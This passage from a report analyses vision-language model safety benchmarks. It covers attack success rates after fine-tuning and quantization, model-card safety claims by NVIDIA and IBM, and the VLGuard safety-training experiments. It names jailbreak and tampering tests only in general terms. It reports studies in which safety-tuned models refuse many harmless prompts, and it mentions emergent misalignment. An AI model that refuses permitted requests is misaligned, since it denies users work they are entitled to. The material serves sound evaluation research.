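| DUAL-Bench | Needless refusals; small changes to the image | 18 | Several language models | Released checkpoints only |
| MME-Safety | How well picture and text hide the harm | 17 | A language model | Released checkpoints only, with one doubtful pair |
| MIS | Two pictures per question | 14 | GPT-4o | Rescored after safety training |
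| HoliSafe | Safe and unsafe pictures and text | Several open families, six safety-tuned versions | Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rescored after safety training |

None of the main results for these six suites includes a planned comparison after benign or harmful fine-tuning, a swap of the encoder or connector, or an ablation. All six suites are for general use, and the finding may not extend to others. Developers of suites for medical or robotic models, or for models that keep learning after release, have more reason to include such a comparison. TamperBench already includes modification in its tests of text-only language models.

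Shi, Shao and colleagues warn in their introduction that personalised open models may carry greater risks because they often lack central oversight and strong safeguards, but they report using official weights for every model they tested. Lingua-SafetyBench compares Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, whose average ASR falls from 53.8% to 46.5% and then 31.3%. These are successive releases by one developer, so the trend is little evidence of what happens when a user fine-tunes any of them.

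Older suites have a longer history of reuse, so the second table gives their contents and what researchers have done with them since.

| Older suite | Contents | Use with modified models |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 500 harmful requests shown as text in an image | Rescored after safety training, and during the training that adds vision to a language model |
| SIUO | Harmless pictures and texts that are harmful together; counts range from 167 to about 300 | The same two uses |
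| RTVLM | About 5,200 safety-related questions and answers | Safety training |
| VLGuard | 2,000 unsafe and 1,000 harmless training examples | Safety training |
| SafeBench | About 2,300 examples in eight categories | None in the studies discussed here |

FigStep and SIUO show that a suite's grade can change after publication, when other researchers run it on modified models.

### What a score after safety training can tell

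Ding and colleagues did more rescoring than most. They made 4,000 training examples with largely the same process they had used for the MIS test, and paired them with answers that describe the pictures, explain the danger and respond safely. They then added 500 ordinary questions and fine-tuned four open models on the data. On the easy test cases, the attack success rate fell from 80.1% to 0.2% for InternVL2.5-8B, and from between 81% and 95% to below 2% for the other three.

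This is a good result for the training method, but it doesn't help the hospital, whose X-ray adapter learns from scans and reports that contain no examples of declining a harmful request. The hospital and Ding and colleagues both have a score S(T(θ)), but with a different T. Ding and colleagues chose a T that they expected to lower the ASR, and the size of that drop doesn't limit how far ordinary training might raise it.

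The similarity between the training and test data also makes the drop look larger than it might be elsewhere. Ding and colleagues partly addressed this by leaving two categories, privacy and self-harm, out of the training data. The model still became safer in both. They also ran other suites, with these results for InternVL2.5-8B:

| Version | FigStep, ASR | MM-SafetyBench, ASR | SIUO, safe answers | MSSBench, correct in safe situations | MSSBench, correct in unsafe situations |
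|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released checkpoint | 38.8% | 15.6% | 24.9% | 99.7% | 3.0% |
| Safety training on text | 30.6% | 2.5% | 20.6% | 99.3% | 1.0% |
| VLGuard data with reasoned answers | 0.6% | 0.7% | 64.2% | 88.3% | 35.4% |
| MIS training data | 0.6% | 0.5% | 71.3% | 87.7% | 40.0% |

Safety training on text had mixed effects. It cut the ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 15.6% to 2.5%, but the share of safe answers on SIUO fell from 24.9% to 20.6%. Someone who ran only MM-SafetyBench would have concluded that this version was much safer. SIUO is a small suite and the losses on it are small, so they may be partly noise.

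SafeGround, presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026, gives similar evidence. It compares original image-text models with safety-tuned ones, and the tuned model is less safe on safe queries. SafeGround is therefore a partial exception among the suites that rescore after safety training, because its comparison can reveal harm done by the modification. But the modification is safety training, so the result doesn't extend to an X-ray adapter or a replaced encoder.

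On MSSBench, training on the MIS data raised the model's score in unsafe situations by 37 points but lowered its score in safe ones by 12. A model that answers everything would score about 100% in safe situations and 0% in unsafe ones, a model that refuses everything would get the reverse, and one that refuses at random should also get two scores that add up to about 100. The released checkpoint's scores add up to 102.7, so it barely distinguishes the two situations. After training, the sum is 127.7, so the model distinguishes them better.

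Training with blunter refusals made that trade-off worse. When Ding and colleagues trained InternVL2.5-8B on VLGuard's original answers, many of which begin with "I'm sorry", the model refused 48.7% of MSSBench's harmless instructions when they came with a plain white image. Its attack success rate on FigStep was zero.

HoliSafe comes closer to measuring the effect of ordinary data. It introduces SafeLLaVA-7B, a safety-tuned version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and varies the number of ordinary question-and-answer examples in the model's training data. The average ASR was 10.4% with no such examples, 14.1% with 5,000 and 19.2% with 15,000. The refusal rate, which was meant to stay low, fell from 1.0% to 0.1%.

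So ordinary examples weakened the effect of safety training even when the same training run included safety data. A user who fine-tunes a released model usually has only ordinary examples. The HoliSafe figures give reason to expect a higher ASR in that case, but they don't measure it, because every version was trained on the full set of safety data.

### Studies that come closer to a user's changes

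Like *SafeMLRM*, *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* uses existing suites to test models after training for a purpose other than safety. It measures the attack success rate and refusal rate of language models every 400 steps as they are trained to process images.

The evaluation used five sets of harmful prompts. SorryBench and WildJailbreak are text only, while MM-SafetyBench, SIUO and FigStep include pictures. The evaluation also used XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process. A rise in refusals on XSTest would show that a model had become more cautious in general.

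This design depends on the text-only prompts because a language model can't process images before the training starts and therefore has no initial score on an image suite. The text-only suites provide a score from before training, which researchers can compare with every later one.

A further comparison may be hidden in MME-Safety. Shi, Lyu and colleagues scored three models with and without a reasoning stage before the answer:

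| Model | Harmful answers without reasoning | Harmful answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2V 11B | 14.7% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 11.3% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.8% | 14.0% |

They attribute the increases to reasoning, which they think weakens safety constraints because the model concentrates on completing the task. But the increase is 29 points for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 1 for Claude, so something other than reasoning may explain why it is so much larger for the Llama pair.

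The two Llama models may have come from different developers. The main text lists the reasoning version under Meta's Llama 3.2 series and doesn't mention fine-tuning, but it may be LLaVA-CoT, a reasoning model of the same size that outside researchers built from Llama 3.2. Palaskar and colleagues tested LLaVA-CoT under that name in VLSU but did not test the model it was built from, so their results can't settle the matter.

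If the reasoning version is an outside fine-tune, MME-Safety scores both a derivative and its parent, and the derivative gave harmful answers about three times as often. The derivative also had a lower share of relevant answers than its parent (70.1% versus 84.1%) and a lower refusal rate (36.0% versus 71.3%). The paper doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning stage from that of the training data. Doing so would require identifying both sets of weights and running the derivative with its reasoning stage switched off.

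## How benchmark scores become safety claims in model cards

Most people who download a model will never read the MM-SafetyBench or VLGuard papers. If they look for safety information at all, they will probably look in the model card or the developer's technical report. For both documents, the developer chooses which benchmarks to run, which judge to use, which version of the model to test and how much of the results to publish.

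These decisions can differ widely. NVIDIA and IBM each ran RTVLM and VLGuard on their own vision-language model, but IBM published the scores and NVIDIA published only the names of the benchmarks.

### NVIDIA lists suites without scores

Nemotron 3 Nano Omni accepts text, images, video and audio and answers in text. NVIDIA released it on 28 April 2026 for business tasks such as reading contracts and searching video. The main model card links to a separate safety and security page, and there is also a technical report.

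The safety page is a completed form. In a field about harmful material in the training and test data, NVIDIA says it used "AEGIS v2, Garak, RTVLM, and VLGuard", along with its own datasets on child safety and dehumanising content. AEGIS is an NVIDIA collection of text labelled by type of harm, and Garak is a program that tries many known attacks on a language model. Only RTVLM and VLGuard are built around pictures. The page gives no scores for any of the four.

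NVIDIA sets a pass mark for AEGIS 1.0, which covers 13 types of harm. The model must score at least 95% overall and have "0 items" in the category on sexual content involving minors, which presumably means no failures there. If the model passed, as the page implies, it scored between 95% and 100%. On a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, that could mean anywhere from 0 to 50 failures. NVIDIA sets no pass mark for RTVLM or VLGuard, so a reader learns only that NVIDIA ran them.

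NVIDIA lists document work in healthcare among this model's uses, so the hospital from the earlier examples might fine-tune it to read referral letters. The hospital could run VLGuard on its own version, but there is no published score for the released checkpoint to compare the result with, so it would have to test that checkpoint too. A careful tester would do this anyway, because scores from different judges aren't comparable. The missing score therefore matters most to readers who can't run the tests themselves.

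Some procedures on the page go beyond a single average score. NVIDIA runs its safety tests with the model's reasoning on and off, which is useful because users can switch it with one setting. The company also tests for needless refusals and reviews every prompt and answer about suicide and self-harm.

Other entries are hard to interpret. NVIDIA writes that "video safety and omni-specific benchmarks are investigated", which could mean that it ran such tests or that it was considering them. It also mentions "ablation studies for safety". In machine learning, an ablation study usually removes one component of a training recipe to see what it contributed. NVIDIA doesn't say on the page what it removed, and nothing there suggests that it disabled the model's refusals and retested it, so the phrase isn't evidence of a tampering test.

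### A safety score inside a speech average

According to NVIDIA's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), the first training stage that combined all types of input used about 14,000 text examples and 9,000 image examples on safety, out of 30.5 million examples. The next stage used 45,000 safety examples out of 6.1 million.

NVIDIA also trained the model to abstain when a picture doesn't contain enough evidence to answer a question. That is sensible for a document reader, but it makes the refusal rate harder to interpret, because the model may decline a safety benchmark prompt for lack of evidence rather than because it recognised harm.

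The evaluation section covers charts, documents, computer screens, video and speech in detail but has no results for RTVLM or VLGuard. The only clear safety score comes from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, presented here as speech. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni scored 100, and Qwen3-Omni, a similar model from Alibaba, scored 97.2.

AdvBench is one of nine parts of a suite called VoiceBench. NVIDIA's nine scores average 89.39, and the main card reports this average under "Voice interaction" without the individual scores. The main card therefore includes a safety result, but as one ninth of a number that most readers would take as a measure of how well the model handles speech.

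An average like this could easily hide a change in a derivative. If the AdvBench score fell from 100 to 55 and the other eight stayed the same, the voice average would fall by five points, to 84.39. Someone comparing the two averages might conclude that fine-tuning had slightly damaged the model's speech recognition. The score also does not cover harmful requests made through images.

### What NVIDIA rescored after modifying its own model

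NVIDIA published Nemotron 3 Nano Omni in three versions. The original takes up 61.5 gigabytes, and two quantized versions take up 32.8 and 20.9. According to NVIDIA, the smallest runs on an RTX 5090, a high-end gaming graphics card, while the original needs a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Individual users are therefore more likely to run a quantized version. NVIDIA made both quantized versions itself, and each is a T(θ), where θ is the original's weights.

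NVIDIA compared the accuracy of the original model and two quantized versions. Across nine tests of image, video and audio understanding, the original averaged 65.80, the larger quantized version 65.40 and the smaller one 65.43. In the technical report, NVIDIA extends the comparison to 25 tests and gives a median loss of less than 1%. The individual results it lists are for tasks such as reading charts, understanding long documents and transcribing speech, and none of them is a safety score.

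NVIDIA quantized only the backbone and left the encoders and connectors at their original precision. The backbone also generates the refusals, so it would have been worth checking whether the model still refused after quantization. The safety page doesn't identify which of the three versions NVIDIA tested.

This doesn't show that the quantized versions are less safe, and a loss of 0.4 points on charts and videos makes a collapse in refusals seem unlikely. But a chart-reading test contains nothing a model should refuse, and Casper and colleagues list quantization among the changes known to impair model safety.

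NVIDIA had built the new model by adding encoders and connectors to an existing language model, Nemotron 3 Nano, and wanted to keep that model's ability with text. It therefore also compared the two models on eight text-only benchmarks. Scores fell from 89.1 to 82.1 on competition mathematics and from 68.3 to 63.2 on a coding benchmark, but rose from 71.5 to 74.2 on following instructions.

The same design would have worked for safety, but the published comparison doesn't include a text-only safety suite. NVIDIA evidently thinks it's worth checking how a modification affects a model's abilities, and has the means to do so.

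### IBM's scores and how it describes them

*Granite Vision* (2025) describes an IBM model with about 3 billion parameters that reads documents, tables and charts. IBM built it by adding an image encoder and a vision connector to its language model Granite 3.1-2B-Instruct, then training the connector and the language model together on about 20 million pairs of images and text.

For its first safety test, IBM used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, to rate each answer from 0 to 10, where higher is better. The table gives the average ratings. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the plain average of the other six.

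| Model | VLGuard, unsafe | VLGuard, safe-unsafe | RTVLM, misleading | RTVLM, politics | RTVLM, racial | RTVLM, jailbreak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Vision | 6.5 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5.3 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 8.7 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 6.0 |

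IBM concludes that Granite Vision "performs comparably to other baselines". This is a fair description of its results against LLaVA-1.5, and it does better than SmolVLM on five of the six measures. But it scores lower than Phi-3.5-Vision on all six. The gap is widest on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Granite Vision scores 4.5 on these and Phi-3.5-Vision scores 9.3. This is Granite Vision's weakest result, and IBM's conclusion doesn't reflect it.

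IBM also asks readers to consider that Granite Vision is the lightest model in the comparison, but IBM's own capability results list Granite Vision at 3 billion parameters and SmolVLM at 2.2 billion. The "2B" in Granite Vision's full name refers only to the backbone, which may explain the mistake.

The ratings are also harder to use than an attack success rate. A model averages 6.5 if GPT-4V rates half of its answers 10 and the other half 3, or if it rates every answer 6.5. There are many poor answers in the first case and possibly none in the second, so nobody can convert Granite Vision's 6.5 on the unsafe part of VLGuard into a share of unsafe answers.

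Anyone repeating the test on a derivative would also have to work out what the "safe-unsafe" column measures. IBM describes it as unsafe images with safe instructions, but the paper also says that VLGuard pairs its safe images with both safe and unsafe instructions, which suggests that the column covers safe images with unsafe instructions.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

IBM's second test treats safety as a classification task. The team showed Granite Vision the unsafe examples from VLGuard and asked it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the image and instruction were harmful. The model was right 86.0% of the time. IBM defines accuracy as one minus the ASR, so this would be an ASR of 14%.

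Like the labelling task in VLSU, IBM's test measures whether a model recognises harm, not how it would respond, so this figure isn't comparable with an attack success rate from MM-SafetyBench. Because the test included only unsafe examples, a model that answered "Yes" to everything would score 100%.

IBM then raised the accuracy to 96.2% with a method it calls Safety Vectors. The method uses attention heads, the components in each layer that determine which earlier words and image patches the model draws on at a given point. It has three steps:

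1. Run labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests through the model and record each head's activations at the last token. For each head, calculate the average for the harmful examples and the average for the harmless ones.
2. Check how well each head separates the two groups, and keep only the best ones.
3. For a new request, let every remaining head vote for the group whose average is closer to its own activations. The majority decides.

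If h is a head's activations for the new request and μ_c is that head's average for group c, the head votes for

the c with the largest cos(h, μ_c)

where cos is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The method needs few examples and doesn't change the model's weights.

IBM calls this a separate module. It classifies requests much as a guard model does, but uses Granite Vision's own activations. Anyone who runs the weights without the module is using the model that scored 86.0%.

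The method may also stop working properly after fine-tuning. The averages come from the released checkpoint, and further training changes the activations that the method compares with them. An archive that had fine-tuned Granite Vision on its own documents could recalculate the averages with fresh examples, but it would need to measure the accuracy again because IBM's results cover only the model it released.

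The safety comparison also leaves out Granite 3.1-2B-Instruct, the language model IBM started from. As with NVIDIA's model, the published scores therefore don't show whether adding vision weakened the refusals the language model had learned.

### A guard model's score belongs to the guard

Neither NVIDIA's list for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni nor IBM's safety evaluation includes MM-SafetyBench. NVIDIA did use the benchmark for a similarly named guard model, which *Nemotron 3 Content Safety 4B* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes. The guard model receives a user's text and image, and optionally another model's answer, and labels each as safe or unsafe.

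Two general models are far too few to estimate how often developers report MM-SafetyBench. They do show how easily a reader could mistake the guard's result for the general model's, because a search for "MM-SafetyBench" and "Nemotron 3" leads to the guard's result.

NVIDIA tested the guard on MM-SafetyBench, VLGuard, FigStep and two multilingual suites. It reports an average accuracy of 84% on the multimodal tests and calls this "industry-leading accuracy for its size". The caption of the accompanying chart identifies the measure as an F1 score, which combines two rates:

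F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and R is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. In a suite made up entirely of harmful prompts, P is always 100%, so an F1 of 84% would mean that the guard caught about 72% of the prompts.

Even a perfect guard score would reveal nothing about the model behind the guard. Let a be the ASR of the main model on its own, and let r be the share of its unsafe answers that the guard blocks. The ASR of the two together is

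a × (1 − r)

Suppose a model has an ASR of 40% and the guard blocks 90% of its unsafe answers, so their combined ASR is 4%. If fine-tuning raises the model's ASR to 70% and the guard works as well as before, the combined ASR rises to only 7%, but anyone who runs the derivative without the guard is using a model with an ASR of 70%. The guard's own score is 90% in both cases, so it gives no information about the model's ASR without the guard.

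In practice r may change too. If fine-tuning makes a model write in a different style or language, a guard trained on other kinds of answers may miss more of the model's harmful answers.

The guard is itself a derivative model, which NVIDIA made by training a LoRA adapter on Gemma 3 4B, a vision-language model from Google DeepMind. A modified vision-language model therefore has a published result on MM-SafetyBench, but the result measures how well it classifies other people's requests. It doesn't show whether the model would still refuse a harmful request if somebody used it as a chatbot. NVIDIA had little reason to test this because the model returns only labels.

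### An outside test of Qwen3-VL

The January 2026 safety report by Ma and colleagues, most of them at universities, gives a better idea of how much one model's scores can vary. For the standard image-and-text test, they gave Qwen3-VL and four other models 4,852 prompts from four suites, with no added safety instructions. They counted an answer as safe if the model refused or produced only harmless content.

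| Suite | Prompts | Qwen3-VL, safe | Gemini 3 Pro, safe | GPT-5.2, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemeSafetyBench (internet memes) | 390 | 80.7% | 72.9% | 88.7% |
| MIS (several pictures per question) | 510 | 74.5% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| USB-SafeBench (many types of harm) | 3,785 | 79.9% | 82.0% | 92.7% |
| SIUO (harmless parts, harmful together) | 167 | 98.2% | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Average of the four suites | | 83.3% | 82.5% | 92.1% |

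Qwen3-VL ranks second of the five models, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, when the average gives each benchmark equal weight, so that SIUO's 167 prompts count as much as USB-SafeBench's 3,785. If every prompt counts equally instead, Qwen3-VL falls to about 80.0% and Gemini 3 Pro to about 81.5%, and they swap places. Neither way of averaging is wrong, so a developer could truthfully call Qwen3-VL the second safest using the first, and a competitor could dispute that using the second.

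The range is much wider across the whole evaluation. Qwen3-VL gave safe answers to 33.4% of text-only attacks designed to get around a model's safeguards and 78.9% of attacks that involved images. Someone writing a model card could choose a figure anywhere between 33% and 98% for the same model, so a safety claim needs to include the name of the test suite.

Ma and colleagues used Qwen3Guard as the judge for the image-and-text suites. Qwen3Guard comes from the same developer as Qwen3-VL, and the two may reflect similar standards of what counts as safe. That could favour Qwen3-VL, although the results don't show whether it did. The text-only evaluation may be biased against Qwen3-VL, because the researchers first used a Qwen model to remove the easy prompts from three of the five suites. The remaining prompts may be particularly difficult for Qwen models.

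The summary also overstates the results in places, even though the outside evaluator has no product to promote here. According to the abstract, all the models degraded substantially under attack, in both text and vision. But in the image-and-text results, GPT-5.2's score rose from 92.1% in the standard test to 97.2% under attack, and Grok 4.1 Fast's rose slightly, from 68.0% to 68.3%. The two tests also use different prompts, so even a fall from one to the other would not directly measure the attacks' effect.

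Even so, the standard test is reported in more detail than NVIDIA's safety page: it gives the number of prompts, the scoring rule, the judge and a separate result for each suite. Someone with a derivative of Qwen3-VL could run the same four suites and compare the scores if they knew exactly which model had been tested. But the results are labelled only "Qwen3-VL", a name shared by models ranging from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters.

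The evidence from these four evaluations looks like this:

| Model | Image-safety suites | Published results | Safety scores after modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | RTVLM, VLGuard | Names of suites only | None; quantized versions scored for accuracy |
| Granite Vision | RTVLM, VLGuard | Ratings from 0 to 10; accuracy at recognising harm | None |
| Nemotron 3 Content Safety | MM-SafetyBench, VLGuard, FigStep | Accuracy as a guard | None for its own refusals |
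| Qwen3-VL, tested by Ma and colleagues | MemeSafetyBench, MIS, USB-SafeBench, SIUO | Share of safe answers on each suite | None in the standard test |

### What developers report about modified versions

Casper and colleagues looked at the same gap across the largest open-weight models and found that the technical reports for most of them contain no tampering tests. The only one they knew of that had undergone adversarial fine-tuning before release was gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight language model, which OpenAI fine-tuned for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it could become.

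Since gpt-oss processes only text, their finding implies that no developer of a leading open-weight vision-language model had published such a test by the time they wrote. Some developers may have run one privately, since companies don't publish much of their testing, or the researchers may have missed a published result. The finding concerns frontier models, so it may not apply to small ones like Granite Vision.

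A model card describes the model that the developer released, and neither NVIDIA nor IBM claims that its safety results hold for anyone else's version. NVIDIA warns in its main card that using foundation and fine-tuned models in a larger system "requires additional testing using use-case-specific data". No developer can test an X-ray adapter that a hospital hasn't made yet, so it would be unfair to treat the released checkpoint's score as a promise about that adapter.

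There is also no agreed testing procedure. Casper and colleagues point out that two recent toolkits offer sets of tampering tests, but neither covers the full range of modifications, and results can change with details such as the learning rate. A company that publishes a bad result from a test of its own design could look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing.

A good result would also need checking. Developers of defences against tampering often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best such defences withstand only several hundred training steps when other teams attack them. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one step usually processes several examples, but Casper and colleagues still treat the contrast as a sign that the defences are weaker than first reported.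 They also worry that, without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that improve a score and do little else.

The developers' reply is more convincing for modifications that nobody could have foreseen than for those that the developer makes or expects. NVIDIA produced the quantized versions of Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, published them on the same day as the original and had already tested their accuracy. It also had RTVLM and VLGuard available. Running both suites on all three versions would have given users of the quantized ones a safety score for the weights they download.

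Ordinary fine-tuning is only slightly harder to anticipate. NVIDIA released part of its training data and code with the model to help others develop it further, and IBM chose a licence that permits modification. Either company could have fine-tuned its model on a few thousand harmless documents, rerun the same suites and published both sets of scores. This wouldn't predict the score of every derivative, but it would give the hospital or the archive some idea of how much the score in the card might change.

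## What fine-tuning does to a vision-language model's safety

The MM-SafetyBench results did not show whether LLaVA-1.5's weaknesses came from Vicuna, its backbone, or from the training that turned Vicuna into a vision-language model. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, tested this by giving both models the same questions. They also built VLGuard, the suite that NVIDIA and IBM later ran on their own models, and used part of it to restore the refusals through training. The models in the paper date from 2023, so their exact scores are mostly of historical interest.

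### Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5 on the same questions

Developers usually train vision-language models on questions about images paired with suitable answers, a step called visual instruction tuning. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, this step also changed the backbone, the language model each was built on. Zong and colleagues compared three such models with their original backbones using only text, so any difference in the answers had to come from the training rather than from an image.

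They used AdvBench's roughly 500 harmful instructions and XSTest, which has 250 harmless questions that sound alarming and 200 unsafe ones. They scored the answers by string matching, counting an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the refusal phrases on a fixed list. The attack success rate (ASR) and the refusal rate therefore add up to 100% here, unlike in MM-SafetyBench. As a check, they also classified the answers with the guard model Llama Guard.

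| ASR on text-only prompts | AdvBench, string matching | AdvBench, Llama Guard | XSTest unsafe, string matching | XSTest unsafe, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.3% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 1.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.5% | 6.9% | 26.5% | 11.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.4% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.1% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% | 6.5% |

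The attack success rate (ASR) rose in all three pairs when measured by string matching. Llama Guard's classifications also show a rise for the two smaller vision-language models, but almost no change for the 13-billion-parameter one, which gave about one more unsafe answer in 500 on AdvBench. That model's weakness appears mainly when the prompt also includes an instruction to begin with an agreeing phrase. On those prompts, the ASR based on Llama Guard is 65.4% for Vicuna-13B and 82.1% for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

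All three models also refused fewer harmless questions than their backbones did. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 74.0% for its backbone, Vicuna-7B. MiniGPT-v2 answered 88.8%, compared with 68.4% for its backbone. The training seems to have made the models more likely to answer in general, which improves their results on XSTest's harmless questions but worsens them on its harmful ones.

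These results don't show that the images caused the change. LLaVA-1.5's training data also included ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and training on text alone can weaken refusals.

### Harmful examples in ordinary data

Zong and colleagues then ran Llama Guard on the training data. It flagged 247 of LLaVA-1.5's examples as unsafe, including sexual material, insults against religions and prompts for getting around safeguards. That is well under a tenth of a percent of the data, although Llama Guard probably missed some. The builders of LLaVA-1.5 had apparently fine-tuned it on a small amount of harmful data by accident.

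Zong and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 without these examples to see how much they mattered. The 7B model's ASR on XSTest's unsafe questions, measured by string matching, fell from 26.5% to 22.5%, still far above Vicuna's 9.5%. They conclude that cleaning the data only partly restores safety. This is fair for the 7B model, but the 13B model reached 6.5%, only a percentage point above its backbone.

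The models trained on the cleaned data also did better on FigStep. With Llama Guard as the judge, the 7B model's attack success rate fell from 88.8% with the original data to 72.6% with the cleaned data, and the 13B model's fell from 88.1% to 73.3%. Vicuna can't process images, so it has no FigStep score for comparison. These results suggest that a small number of bad examples affected how the models handled images, but that most of the problem remained without them.

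On AdvBench, whether cleaning helped the 7B model depends on the scoring method. Its attack success rate fell from 6.5% to 5.8% when measured by string matching but rose from 6.9% to 9.4% when measured with Llama Guard.

String matching and Llama Guard both make mistakes. In an example from the paper, LLaVA-1.5-13B was asked for a fake product review and wrote a cheerful one about a smartphone. String matching correctly counted the response as a failure because it contained no refusal phrase. Llama Guard classified it as safe, presumably because nothing in the review looks harmful. Zong and colleagues prefer string matching for this reason.

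String matching can fail in the other direction, as *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) shows for text-only models. In one example, the model replied that it's best to be respectful and kind to others online. This reply wouldn't help an attacker, but it contains none of the listed refusal phrases. The paper's refusal check and Llama Guard disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers (10.6%).

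Many of the changes in the table above are smaller than that. Fine-tuning can also change how a model words its refusals, which would shift a string-matching score even if the model became no more willing to help with harmful requests.

### How VLGuard is built

VLGuard has 2,000 images for training and 1,000 for testing. They come from five existing collections, which contain private photographs, hateful memes, political memes, objects such as weapons and cigarettes, and deceptive advertisements. The harmful material falls into four broad categories: privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech.

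GPT-4V classified each image as harmful or harmless and then wrote the accompanying text. For a harmful image, it wrote one instruction and a refusal that explains the problem. In one example, an image containing a recommended cure for ringing in the ears is paired with an instruction to follow this advice. For a harmless image, it wrote one acceptable instruction with an answer and one unacceptable instruction with a refusal. For example, a photograph of a woman listening to a musician comes with an acceptable question about her expression and an unacceptable request for personal details about the people shown.

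The paper's main text lists 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless training images, but a table in the appendix gives the reverse. The table is probably right, because its counts for the individual types of harm add up to 1,023. Either way, there are 2,000 unsafe training examples, because each image has exactly one.

The test images form three subsets:

- safe-safe, with 558 harmless images and acceptable instructions;
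- safe-unsafe, with the same 558 images and unacceptable instructions;
- unsafe, with 442 harmful images.

If IBM kept these labels, the "safe-unsafe" column in its Granite Vision results covers harmless images with unacceptable instructions.

Zong and colleagues use the safe-safe subset to measure helpfulness and the other two to measure safety. The ten models they tested failed to refuse 62% to 99% of the safe-unsafe prompts and 42% to 99% of the unsafe images. String matching may overstate the second range, because it would count a response as a failure if it described a hateful meme and explained what was wrong with it but didn't use a refusal phrase.

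### Training the refusals back in

Zong and colleagues tried two ways of using the training images. In post-hoc fine-tuning, they trained a finished model on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples. In mixed fine-tuning, they added VLGuard to the model's original training data and repeated the visual instruction tuning.

Both worked well on the prompts tested. After post-hoc fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 87.5% to 0.9% on the safe-unsafe subset and from 90.4% to 0% on FigStep, which other researchers built. MiniGPT-v2 improved less and still failed to refuse 12.4% of the unsafe images.

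Three human evaluators compared answers from LLaVA models before and after safety tuning, using 30 prompts from each subset and not knowing which model had written which answer. They preferred the safety-tuned models in at least 90% of the comparisons on unsafe prompts and had no clear preference on harmless prompts.

Leaving out the ordinary examples made the model far too cautious. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91.2% of XSTest's harmless questions before the training, 41.6% after training on VLGuard alone, and 80.8% after training on VLGuard with the 5,000 ordinary examples. Plain text examples from a different source worked about as well as LLaVA's own data.

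This problem persists in newer models. Shayegani and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Rong and colleagues, in which Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 21.0% of the harmless prompts in MOSSBench. It refused 95.0% of them after fine-tuning on VLGuard and 64.0% after fine-tuning on Think-in-Safety, another safety dataset.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar drawback for text-only models. After training on attack prompts paired with refusals, an 8-billion-parameter model refused 74% to 84% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, up from 20% to 22%. The refusal rate of a control version trained without the attack prompts rose by only 8 to 10 points, so most of the increase came from the safety data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

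The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes Robust-VLGuard, a successor to VLGuard that also includes images that don't match their text and aims to make models less sensitive to visual noise.

### Safety training on text does little for pictures

Zong and colleagues also replaced VLGuard with an existing safety set that contains only text. They kept the same 5,000 ordinary examples and compared the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

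| ASR | AdvBench (text) | VLGuard, safe-unsafe | VLGuard, unsafe | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 6.5% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 90.4% |
| After training on text only | 0.0% | 85.1% | 56.6% | 87.0% |
| After training on VLGuard | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The two trained models appeared equally safe on AdvBench, but one of them still failed to refuse 87% of the harmful requests on FigStep. Ding and colleagues' safety training on text also helped little on FigStep, though it helped a good deal on MM-SafetyBench. So how far refusals carry over from text to pictures depends on the model and the kind of picture.

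How often a model refuses harmful requests also depends on the task, even when every request includes an image. Shayegani and colleagues tested models on two tasks, answering questions about an image and locating what the user asks about in it (grounding). On Asimov-2.0, a safety dataset not used in their training, one model refused 45.7% of harmful requests when answering questions and 4.9% when grounding. After safety training that covered both tasks, it refused 68.9% when grounding.

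### A narrow harmful dataset

Earlier research found that training a language model on one kind of bad example, such as insecure code, could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) studied whether harmful fine-tuning also causes this in vision-language models.

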